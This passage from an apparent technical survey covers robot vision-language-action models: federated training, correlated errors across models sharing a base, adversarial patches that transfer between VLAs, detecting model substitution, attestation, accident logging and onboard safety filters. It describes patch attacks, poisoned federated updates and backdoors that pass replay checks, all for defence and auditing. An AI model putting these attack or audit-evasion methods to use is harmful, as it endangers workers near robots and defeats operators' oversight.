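Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared federated fine-tuning with pooling all the data. In simulation, they divided 40 tasks among eight sites, so that no two sites trained on the same task.

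| Model | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.8% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA | 90.0% | 75.3% |

The federated figures are the best score from each run, so they are somewhat inflated. With π0.5, sites could send a 0.24-gigabyte add-on to the weights instead of 7.24 gigabytes, without lowering the success rate. On real arms at two and three sites, pooled training still outperformed federated training, which the researchers attribute to differences in how the sites' arms were calibrated.

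With federated learning, a compromised site can still send harmful changes, and these are harder to investigate because the server never sees the recordings. The usual form of averaging gives more weight to sites with more data, so a dishonest site could gain influence by overstating how much it has.

Outlier-resistant averaging limits how much one site can change the shared model. Suppose four sites propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a compromised fifth site proposes −50. The ordinary average is −9.2, which would wreck the model, but the median is 1.0. An attacker can still send changes within the normal range.

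The evidence for outlier-resistant averaging comes from machine learning outside robotics. *FLAME* (2025), a federated benchmark for robot arms, cites a 2017 paper on the subject, and the three averaging methods that Duan and colleagues tested were not designed to resist an attacker. Outlier-resistant averaging may be hard to apply to robots because honest sites differ so much. A site with an unusual gripper or a task no other site does will send changes that look like outliers, and the server may discard what that site needed the shared model to learn.

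## Shared errors when different makers build on the same models

Many competing robot companies start from the same published models, even though they don't share a gateway or a training loop. If those models have a common weakness, robots from different makers could fail in the same situations. A customer who buys from two suppliers as insurance would then get less protection than expected.

### The parts under the robot models

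Most VLA makers, like OpenVLA's developers, take a public vision-language model and train it further to output movements. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) names the base models of three VLAs, and other documents name more.

| Robot model | Built on | Vision encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) |
|---|---|---|
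| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B, which contains Meta's Llama 2 | DINOv2 and SigLIP |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | The same |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | The same |
| π0.5 | Google's PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP-based |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (planning model) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google's own |

OpenVLA and π0.5 have different language models, but both process pictures with a version of SigLIP. OpenVLA, UniVLA and π0.5 also overlap in their data. Each has a version trained for LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, so a weakness that LIBERO can't reveal could survive in all three. Some makers share a whole VLA. In the fleet-learning study, the 96 AgiBot robots used Physical Intelligence's π0.

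This map is partial, because a company that sells a closed robot doesn't have to publish what it started from.

Many developers download these parts from Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it is buying the company. Nvidia already makes the GR00T models, the Jetson computers inside many robots and most of the GPUs that serve hosted models. The purchase gives one company a part in several layers that rival robot makers depend on, though it doesn't put the same weights in every robot.

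### The monoculture argument

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the worry about it in 2021, with hiring as a main example. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they showed that welfare can fall even if the shared algorithm is better than any alternative available to each firm.

1. Each firm picks the most accurate algorithm it can get, so many firms pick the same one.
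2. That algorithm misjudges the same applicant at every firm.
3. When firms judge separately, an applicant whom one firm misjudges can still find a place at another. Shared mistakes remove that second chance.
4. The group can therefore end up worse off, although every firm chose sensibly.

Bommasani and colleagues extended this in 2022 to firms that use different systems that share components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes their "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that separate systems are more likely to reject the same people if they are built on the same foundation model or training data.

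Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with real CVs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In their simulation, every firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of different models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and firms should agree to reject them, so the gap overstates the harm.

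*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a paper by philosophers, questions whether monoculture raises the risk that every firm rejects the same person. It also cautions against a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop.

The argument only partly applies to robots. The first premise holds in Bommasani and colleagues' version, since makers share parts and then train them differently. The second is weaker because, although twenty firms can read the same CV, two makers' robots normally see different rooms through different cameras. If the robots shared a weakness with glass shelves, for example, it would show up wherever there were glass shelves, but at different times.

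The third premise changes most. If a robot drops a box on someone's foot, the injury is the same whether or not another company's robot would have held on. As with the beta factor, shared errors change how such accidents cluster but don't raise their average number. The clustering matters to a hospital that keeps a second supplier in case the first one's robots fail, and to an operator that uses one company's model to check another's.

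Using a mix of models can also raise a fleet's overall failure rate. If one model fails in 2% of tasks and another in 6%, a fleet split evenly between them fails in 4%, twice as often as a fleet that uses only the better model.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

The best evidence on shared errors comes from language models, and it applies most directly to planning models, many of which are language models. Kim and colleagues took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

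| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer therefore can't always tell from the label whether two products will make different errors.

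Comparing shared errors with random guessing overstates how closely models' errors are related, because some wrong options attract almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this. The study put questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each, and for each pair of models used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the most agreement possible, shared errors averaged about 0.14, which is above chance but much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

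They also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They compressed two models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions, first separately and then together, because similar texts compress better together. After a correction for simple character frequencies, the pairs with the most different answers scored 0.086 for shared errors, and the pairs with the most similar answers scored 0.167. Comparing the answers' meanings didn't show this difference.

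Shared errors weaken any system that relies on several models. If r is the correlation between two models' errors, averaging n models is worth about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models estimating quantities had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Shared errors also weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

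*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers, which resembles a model that checks a robot's plan. Judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Suppose that a planner and its checker each go wrong in a share p of cases. Then

chance that both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

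If a planner and its checker are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong in 2.2% of cases, about nine times as often. The checker still catches more than half of the planner's mistakes, but far fewer than the 95% the operator would expect from two independent systems.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' answers strayed on 62 tasks. Most of the models' scores had a correlation of about 0.90 with one another, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini, the two best models, was only 0.12. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors, though the tasks and measures differ. Shared parts also can't fully explain shared errors, since the small models that estimated quantities were no more alike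 within a family than across families.

### Thirteen models and four kinds of failure

In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models from several companies on 42 simulated tasks, giving them the same robot tools, such as a command that moves the gripper to a given position. They sorted the failures of thirteen models into four types.

| Type of failure | Example | How often it happened |
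|---|---|---|
| Misreading the scene | Taking an inverted cup for an upright one | 12–24% of attempts for older Qwen models, 0% for several stronger models |
| Imprecise pointing | Picking different spots for the same feature in two camera views | At least 31.5% of the relevant tool calls |
| Wrong geometry | Reversing a conversion between coordinate systems | 47–82% of calculations for older Qwen models, 0% for GPT-6.1 Sol |
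| Poor choice of grasp | Not turning the wrist before grasping | 26% for GLM, less for newer Qwen and GPT models |

The list gives common names for types of error, but the models did not all make the same errors. Two of the four types had disappeared in some models, and only imprecise pointing was frequent in all of them. All the models used the same tools, which may have contributed to the failures they had in common.

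Even identical failure rates wouldn't show that two models fail on the same attempts. Suppose each model chooses a bad grasp in 20% of attempts. Both could fail on the same 20%, they could never fail on the same attempt, or, if their errors are independent, both would fail on about 4% of attempts. Measuring the overlap requires comparing the models attempt by attempt, on the same tasks with the objects in the same places.

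### Pictures that fool several models

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker designs to confuse a vision system. In three studies, researchers made patches with one model and tested them on others. The patches covered about 5% of the camera image, roughly a 22-centimetre square in a view one metre across.

The pattern in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) pushes OpenVLA's internal description of the scene as far as possible from the true one. In *VLA-Hijack* (2026), the model instead mistakes the patch for the robot's own arm. Pang and colleagues assumed an attacker who has no access to any VLA and designs the patch using only the public base model. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that each VLA completed.

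| Study | Patch made with | VLA attacked | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 98% | – | 6% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | π0 | 92% | – | 86% |
| *VLA-Hijack* | OpenVLA | UniVLA | 95% | 93% | 26% |
| *VLA-Hijack* | OpenVLA | CronusVLA | 92% | 90% | 79% |
| Pang and colleagues | Prismatic-7B | OpenVLA | 69% | 49% | 33% |
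| Pang and colleagues | Prismatic-7B | UniVLA | 93% | 68% | 46% |
| Pang and colleagues | PaliGemma-3B | π0.5 | 97% | 95% | 94% |

The attacks worked best between closely related models. OpenVLA-OFT is a further-trained version of OpenVLA, and UniVLA has the same base. They had little effect on π0 and π0.5. Pang and colleagues also show why the attacks need to be compared with a random patch. Even a plain grey square, placed at random, cut OpenVLA's success rate from 69% to 48%, probably because it sometimes hid what the robot needed to see.

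Pang and colleagues then tested patches made with models related to OpenVLA in other ways. A patch made with LLaVA-1.5, which contains the same Llama 2 language model as OpenVLA but a different vision encoder, left OpenVLA's success at 44%. One made with PaliGemma was no more effective than random noise, leaving success at 49%. Sharing only a language model gave little transfer for this attack. The PaliGemma result suggests that related encoders are not enough either, since PaliGemma and OpenVLA both contain a version of SigLIP.

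These figures come from simulation, including the results Lu and colleagues label "physical", which used a patch designed on recordings of real robots. That patch was less effective, leaving OpenVLA-OFT's success rate at 40% instead of 6%. A printed patch on a real wall, in changing light, might be less effective still.

Errors that might otherwise occur at different times could coincide if an attacker put up the same poster in many warehouses on the same morning. The studies show that such an attack could affect several products derived from the same model, but not that those products make the same mistakes without an attack.

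### What makes errors diverge

Further training can make two models' errors differ, but the amount matters. OpenVLA-OFT had extra training and still collapsed. Pang and colleagues attribute π0.5's resistance both to Physical Intelligence's training, which changed a large part of PaliGemma's weights, and to the way the model refines each movement in several steps, which may smooth out a disturbance. Because π0.5 has both features, its result doesn't show which matters more. A customer's light fine-tuning is probably not enough to make the errors differ, for the same reason that backdoors inherited from a base model can survive it.

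Differences in bodies and controllers could make two robots fail in different ways even when they run the same model. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that remains before a shared model can run on a particular robot. Engineers have to connect the model's plans to the skills the robot has, match its outputs to the robot's controller, and handle contact and force. The same command can have different physical effects on two machines, and a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp to lift the same cup.

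Stopping and recovering safely is also part of this work. In a survey, three researchers sorted 21 groups of methods by where most of the work remained, and placed none under safety and recovery. Each maker may therefore be designing its own safe stop, which would help keep failures separate, although the survey didn't measure errors.

Different hardware doesn't correct an error about the scene that two robots share. If both robots' models mistake a glass shelf for empty space, both arms will hit it, even if their grippers differ.

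Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that the software between model and robot also matters. The same Qwen model completed 0.8% of tasks with one set of control tools, 4.3% with another and 25.0% with the researchers' own set. Two companies that use this model with different tools would have very different failure rates, and probably different failures.

### How to measure it directly

A direct test would have robots from several makers attempt the same tasks, with objects in the same starting positions, and record which attempts each robot fails. If two robots each fail 5% of the time, 1,000 matched attempts should produce about 2.5 joint failures if their errors are independent, and about 22 if the correlation is 0.42. At 20 seconds an attempt, each robot would be moving for less than six hours. A correlation of 0.05 would produce about five joint failures, which is too close to 2.5 to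 distinguish reliably with 1,000 attempts.

The test also has to account for how hard each scene is. Suppose that half of the scenes are easy, with a 1% failure rate, and half are hard, with 9%. Two unrelated robots would then fail together in 0.41% of attempts, instead of the 0.25% expected from their 5% average failure rate, because hard scenes are hard for both. Testing pairs of robots with the same base model and pairs with different ones on the same scenes would help isolate the effect of the shared parts.

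Researchers could start inexpensively with published VLAs in simulation, but models trained on the same simulated tasks may fail together for that reason alone. The attack studies already run several VLAs on the same tasks, although they mainly report each model's success rate rather than joint failures.

To find out whether working fleets share errors, their makers would have to pool incident records that give the time, type of scene, model version and base model. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for commercial fleets, and competitors have little reason to show one another their failures. The most dangerous errors would be the hardest to compare because they would be rare. If two robots each make such an error once in 100,000 tasks, and the errors are independent, they would coincide about once in ten billion matched attempts. Even a strong link between the errors could therefore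 go unnoticed for years.

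## Checking which model is answering the robot

A fleet operator can buy from two suppliers, pin a version name and authenticate the server, and still not know which model computed the last action chunk. The provider may have switched to a cheaper copy, a reseller may be passing requests to another model, or an intruder may have replaced the weights. Researchers call this model substitution and have studied it mostly in language models.

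Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set out the problem formally. Let x be an input, such as a prompt or a camera scene, and y an answer. The operator wants to know whether

P_now(y | x) = P_tested(y | x) for every x

where P_now is the probability that the service gives answer y today and P_tested is the probability that the model the operator tested would give it. A single answer rarely settles this, because both models could have produced it. And no number of answers can confirm the equation for scenes that the operator never sends.

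If the developer has published the weights, as with π0, the operator can run them on its own GPU and use the results as a reference. For a closed model, the operator has only the answers it recorded when it accepted the model. Comparing new answers with those can reveal a change since then, but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model at that time.

Servers that run the advertised model also differ in their answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosted copies of two open language models, set to always pick the most probable next word. The answers never exactly matched those the models gave on the researchers' own computers.

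### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two piles of answers.

1. The auditor chooses 20 to 25 fixed prompts.
2. It collects about ten answers to each prompt from the service and ten from the reference model.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same word or word fragment.
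4. It calculates the difference: average matches within the reference pile + average matches within the service's pile − 2 × average matches between the piles.
5. It shuffles the answers into two random piles many times and recalculates. If random piles rarely differ as much as the real ones, the models probably differ.

Suppose answers within each pile match in 20 positions on average, but answers from different piles match in only 14. The difference is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If one model had produced both piles, the difference would be close to zero.

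In controlled trials, the test typically caught a changed model 77% of the time. It was weak only at detecting models whose weights were stored at 16 bits instead of 32. It could also detect, from a model's answers about Wikipedia articles, that the model had been briefly trained further on program code.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, from nine companies, that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven failed, meaning their answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and one differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A wrong setting can cause a failure, so failing doesn't prove deceit. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

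In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers by comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the test. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The study left out official providers and authorised resellers, so its results are weak evidence about companies that buy directly from the developer.

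The resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check but got about 37% of medical questions right, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning short to save money. A robot's planning model could likewise pass an identity check but plan worse than the original.

When Zhang and colleagues ran Gao and colleagues' test on servers whose models they knew, it missed 18.7% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7% of servers running the advertised model. The test does worse when only some requests go to another model. In Cai and colleagues' trials, it was no better than chance once a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of the advertised model.

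*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer test that allows for differences between honest providers. It measures how unlikely each answer is under the genuine model, corrects for shifts that affect all the answers, and counts those that still look odd. When a service sent 10% of requests to another model, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, using 200 requests. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to the same conditions, caught nothing. An audit cost under $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time.

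In one set-up, however, *API-TAIL*'s method also failed to detect the substitution. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, the kind of swap an ordinary rollback or delayed update would cause. The method also needs the genuine weights, so it can't check a closed model.

*AgentProv* (2026) describes the closest method for planning models, which compares the tools a model calls in fixed situations. Small changes to a prompt are more likely to alter a model's wording than which tool it calls.

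### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, the server's chip signs a statement of what it is running. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor and memory that the server's owner can't read or alter. NVIDIA offers this on recent data-centre GPUs. In outline, it works like this:

1. As the server loads its software and weights, the hardware computes a hash, or checksum, of each.
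2. The chip signs the hashes with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. It includes a random number from the operator, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
3. The operator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the version it tested.

A provider can publish the hash of a closed model without revealing its weights. Cai and colleagues measured the overhead in 2025, using an 8-billion-parameter language model on one H100 GPU.

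| Measure | Requests at once | Unsealed | Sealed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first word | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first word | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Word fragments per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Word fragments per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

If the same 9–16% applied to the 97 ms that Physical Intelligence's model took per request, attestation would add 9–16 ms, less than the 20 ms each action lasts at 50 actions a second. This is only a rough estimate, because a VLA also receives images, and encrypting them on their way into the sealed area may take longer than encrypting a short prompt.

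Attestation requires the provider to cooperate, and the operator has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The provider also has to let outsiders inspect its serving software, because otherwise the operator receives the hash of an unknown program. Like a published checksum, a matching hash identifies the checkpoint but doesn't show that it is free of backdoors.

### Proofs of inference

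A proof of inference is a mathematical certificate that a particular answer came from running particular weights on a particular input. The provider first commits to its weights, usually by publishing a hash, and then computes a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

Computing the proof takes far more work than computing the answer. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one answer from MobileNet, a small image-recognition model designed for phones. A robot making two requests a second would send 4,920 requests in that time. Newer systems target language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described their overhead as substantial. No timing for a vision-language-action (VLA) model seems to have been published, and the 2022 figure is a poor guide to how long a proof would take today.

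Proofs may be more useful after an accident. An investigator needs proofs only for the few chunks before the accident and can wait days for them. This works only if the provider committed to its weights beforehand and kept the exact inputs and starting noise.

### Why action chunks need a different test

Gao and colleagues' test counts identical words, so it could work with little change on VLAs such as OpenVLA, which choose each movement from a fixed list of values. But π0 outputs continuous numbers. Two action chunks from the same checkpoint might place the hand at 31.42 and 31.47 centimetres, which the test would not count as a match. There would be almost no matches within either set of outputs or between the two sets, so the difference in match rates would be close to zero whichever model had answered.

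The operator can replace the match count with a measure of closeness,

closeness = e^(−d² / 2s²)

where d is the distance between two chunks and s sets how quickly the score falls as they move apart. The rest of the test stays the same. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *EVE* (2025) already apply tests of this kind to action chunks, but for another purpose. They check whether a robot's successive plans agree, since a sudden disagreement can be a sign that the robot is about to fail. In the former, a simpler distance measure raised more false alarms because a model's plans normally vary at random.

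*Boltz-Flow* (2026) reports that one frozen model given one observation produces chunks whose errors vary substantially with the starting noise. Chunks also depend on the scene, so the operator should compare only those generated from the same stored scene. The operator should store the exact message the robot sent, with the images already resized, because a new camera or resizing program would otherwise look like a new model.

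No published study appears to test, from the operator's side, whether a hosted VLA is still the same model. *VLAQuantBench* (2026) comes closest. It records everything a simulated robot observed over 80 steps and replays the recording through full-precision and compressed versions of the model. The full-precision replay reproduced the original actions exactly in the one recording tested. *LoopQ* (2026) measured how much compression changed π0.5's action chunks when the images and noise stayed the same. Eight-bit weights changed the chunks by about 0.6%, and most four-bit methods changed them by 2–3%.

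Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* that different VLAs can behave very similarly when they succeed at the same task, so a robot's movements are weak evidence of which model is controlling it.

Providers have the related problem of proving that somebody is reselling their model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, hide a secret pattern in the starting noise for some of the chunks and look for traces of it in a suspect robot's movements. With 16 recorded runs, they detected their own model every time, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This doesn't help an operator much, because the provider holds the key. The pattern also usually survives further training and compression, so finding it doesn't show that the model is unchanged.

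### Replaying 200 scenes every night

Suppose an operator stores 200 camera scenes from its own sites. On the day it accepts a checkpoint, it sends each scene to the service 20 times and keeps the 4,000 chunks it gets back. At two requests a second, this takes 33 minutes. Every night after that, it sends each scene once, which takes under two minutes.

To keep the arithmetic simple, take one number from each chunk, such as the hand's sideways position at the end. For each scene, the stored chunks give an average and a normal spread (the standard deviation). The night's score is

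score = sum over all scenes of ((tonight's value − average) / normal spread)²

If nothing has changed, each scene adds about 1 and the total is about 200, give or take 20. A threshold of 260 would produce about one false alarm a year. After an alarm, the operator repeats the test, and two false alarms in a row would happen about once in 365 years.

| Change since the reference day | Average score | Chance of an alarm on one night |
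|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.3% |
| Every scene shifts by half the normal spread | 250 | 33% |
| Every scene shifts by three quarters of it | 312 | 97% |
| One scene shifts by ten times the spread | 300 | Over 90% |
| 10% of requests go to a model three spreads away | 380 | About 99% |
| 10% of requests go to a model one spread away | 220 | 4% |

With a normal spread of 5 millimetres, one night's replay would almost always reveal a general shift of 4 millimetres, or a single scene in which the hand ends 5 centimetres off. If every scene shifts in the same direction, the operator can detect a shift of under 2 millimetres by averaging the signed differences instead.

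These figures assume that the variation is bell-shaped and that its average and spread are known precisely. With only 20 stored chunks per scene, the real threshold would be higher and the test less sensitive. A safer way to set the threshold is to build mock nights, drawing one stored chunk per scene at random and scoring it against the other 19. The threshold is then the score that only about one mock night in 365 exceeds. Scenes where the model picks at random between two routes, such as passing a cup on either side, need the closeness measure, because the average of the two routes matches neither.

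Compression to eight bits would probably go undetected, since a 0.6% change is likely to be much smaller than the variation from noise. If the service lets the operator fix the starting noise, most of that variation disappears and even small changes show up. But alarms from such small changes are harder to interpret, because three compression methods in *LoopQ* had the same task success rate even though their errors differed about twentyfold.

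The test requests must also look like ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Reused robot scenes are easy to recognise because a live camera almost never produces the same picture twice. The operator can spread the requests over the day, send them through ordinary robots' accounts and regularly replace old scenes. The tests would still miss an intruder who alters only the chunks for one chosen robot.

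### Why a backdoor passes

If the checkpoint already had a backdoor on the reference day, the nightly answers will still match the reference. Even a scene containing the trigger would match, because the reference would include the attacker's movement.

If someone plants the backdoor later, the replay can catch it only if the trigger appears in one of the 200 scenes or the extra training also changes ordinary movements. The language-model results suggest that careless retraining often changes ordinary behavior, but an attacker can train the model to avoid this. Sun and colleagues built a harmless hidden response into three VLAs as a mark of ownership, and the marked models still performed normal tasks about as well as before.

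### What to log for an accident investigation

A version identifier has to cover more than the weights. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) output numbers on a standard scale, and separate software converts them into real movements using a table of ranges from the training data. In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) replayed recorded demonstrations in simulation, converting the same numbers with the right table and with one from a related dataset. All 28 succeeded with the right table, but only two did with the wrong one. A hash of the weights would not reveal this mistake, so Tai recommends recording and hashing the conversion data too.

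For each action chunk, the server could sign a short record, and the robot could store it with its own data.

| What to record | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, conversion table and image-processing settings | Which complete version the server claims to have used |
| Numerical precision and serving software version | Whether a change in the serving system could be responsible |
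| Starting noise | How to compute the same chunk again |
| Hash of the request, with the time | Which scene the chunk answered |
| The chunk, and the movements the robot performed | Whether the fault arose in the model or on the robot |

A signature stops the provider from later changing its account of which model ran, because the robot keeps its own copy of the signed record. The signature alone can't prove which model ran, but if an attested chip holds the signing key, the record is also good evidence of that.

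A chunk of 700 numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, so a robot that makes two requests a second around the clock produces only roughly half a gigabyte a day. Images take more space, since three uncompressed pictures of 224 by 224 pixels add 0.45 megabytes per request, or 3.3 gigabytes an hour. The robot could keep the last hour of data, overwriting older data as a flight recorder does, and lock the recording after a collision or a safe stop.

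An investigator who has the images, the noise and the checkpoint could recompute the disputed chunk. *VLAQuantBench*'s exact replay suggests this can work, although different hardware would probably introduce small differences. It also requires the provider to have kept the checkpoint, and an accident investigation can easily outlast a short-lived version such as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. No law or technical standard appears to require a provider to sign a version identifier for each chunk or to archive that version.

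## Onboard safety limits that do not depend on the model

A nightly replay can reveal a changed model only hours after the change, and a signed log helps only after an accident. To stop a harmful movement as it happens, a robot needs an onboard safety layer, a separate controller that can limit or override any command, whichever model sent it. The layer doesn't have to identify the cause of a bad command, because it has to stop an arm from hitting a worker whether the cause is a hacked server, a backdoor or an ordinary update.

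The safety layer can be small because its task is much easier than the VLA's. A rule such as "move no faster than 25 centimetres a second while someone is within a metre" takes a few lines of code, and engineers can test it thoroughly, whereas nobody can check the 3.3 billion parameters of π0 one by one.

### The Simplex architecture and runtime assurance

Engineers have used this principle since the 1990s in a design called the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to about twenty years before the paper, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the architecture's parts.

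- The high-performance controller does the work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has proved it safe.
- The fallback controller is simple and perhaps slow, but engineers have shown that it keeps the machine safe.
- The decision module watches the machine's state and the proposed commands. It switches to the fallback when a command may lead to danger, and back again once the machine is safe and stable.

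In a robot with a hosted vision-language-action (VLA) model, the VLA is the main controller. The backup controller runs on the robot, as does the monitor that decides when to switch to it. The switch works the same way after a fault or an attack, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) notes for drones.

The decision module has to act early enough for the fallback to succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car traveling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall, that hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

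Hobbs and colleagues use "runtime assurance" for any system that checks an unproven controller's commands and alters or replaces the unsafe ones. The unproven controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting "recover" over the radio from another aircraft. An onboard collision-avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

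The main advantage for robot fleets is that engineers don't have to verify the safety layer again when the main controller changes. Simplex was originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update them while they ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A provider that replaces a VLA every few weeks has much the same problem. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. A robot whose safety layer constantly overrides the VLA may be safe, but it will complete few tasks.

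### Control barrier functions

Switching to a fallback interrupts the work, whereas a safety filter changes the model's command as little as it can. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that measures the remaining safety margin. For a hand near a glass, h could be the distance between them. The hand is in the safe region as long as h is zero or more.

An obvious rule would forbid any command that reduces h, but then the hand could never approach anything. The condition in Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, is looser:

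rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large and not at all once it reaches zero. A robot that acts in steps can use the version in Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*:

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

where γ is the largest share of the margin that the robot may use up in one step. Suppose γ is 0.2, the hand starts 30 centimetres from the glass, and a faulty model keeps asking it to move 5 centimetres closer every 50 milliseconds, which is 1 metre a second.

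| Step | Distance to the glass | Model's request | Largest move allowed | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 cm | 5 cm | 6 cm | 5 cm |
| 2 | 25 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 3 | 20 cm | 5 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| 4 | 16 cm | 5 cm | 3.2 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 5 | 12.8 cm | 5 cm | 2.6 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 10 | 4.2 cm | 5 cm | 0.8 cm | 0.8 cm |

Without the filter, the hand would hit the glass at the end of step 6, but the filter keeps slowing it down so that it never reaches the glass. If the model sends a command to move the hand away, the filter does not change it.

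The example assumes that the arm can change speed as fast as the rule requires. Between steps 2 and 3 it has to slow from 1 metre a second to 0.8 in 50 milliseconds, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. An arm that needs 0.4 seconds to stop from 1 metre a second can decelerate at only 2.5 metres per second squared, so it would overshoot. With γ at 0.125, the filter starts to slow the hand at 40 centimetres, and the required deceleration never exceeds 2.5.

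A real arm moves in several directions at once, so at every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the model's that satisfies the condition. Ames and colleagues show that a robot that always obeys the condition stays in the safe region, and that if noise pushes it out, obeying the condition brings it back. The proof assumes the filter has an accurate model of the robot and the correct positions of the objects around it.

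Filters and Simplex have different drawbacks. A filter can make the robot chatter, with commands that jump back and forth, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026). A Simplex system restricts the main controller to states from which engineers have proved the fallback can recover. The paper's design for mobile robots loosens this restriction by choosing among several fallbacks as the situation changes. In tests, it stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by copying demonstrations.

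### Keeping a distance from people

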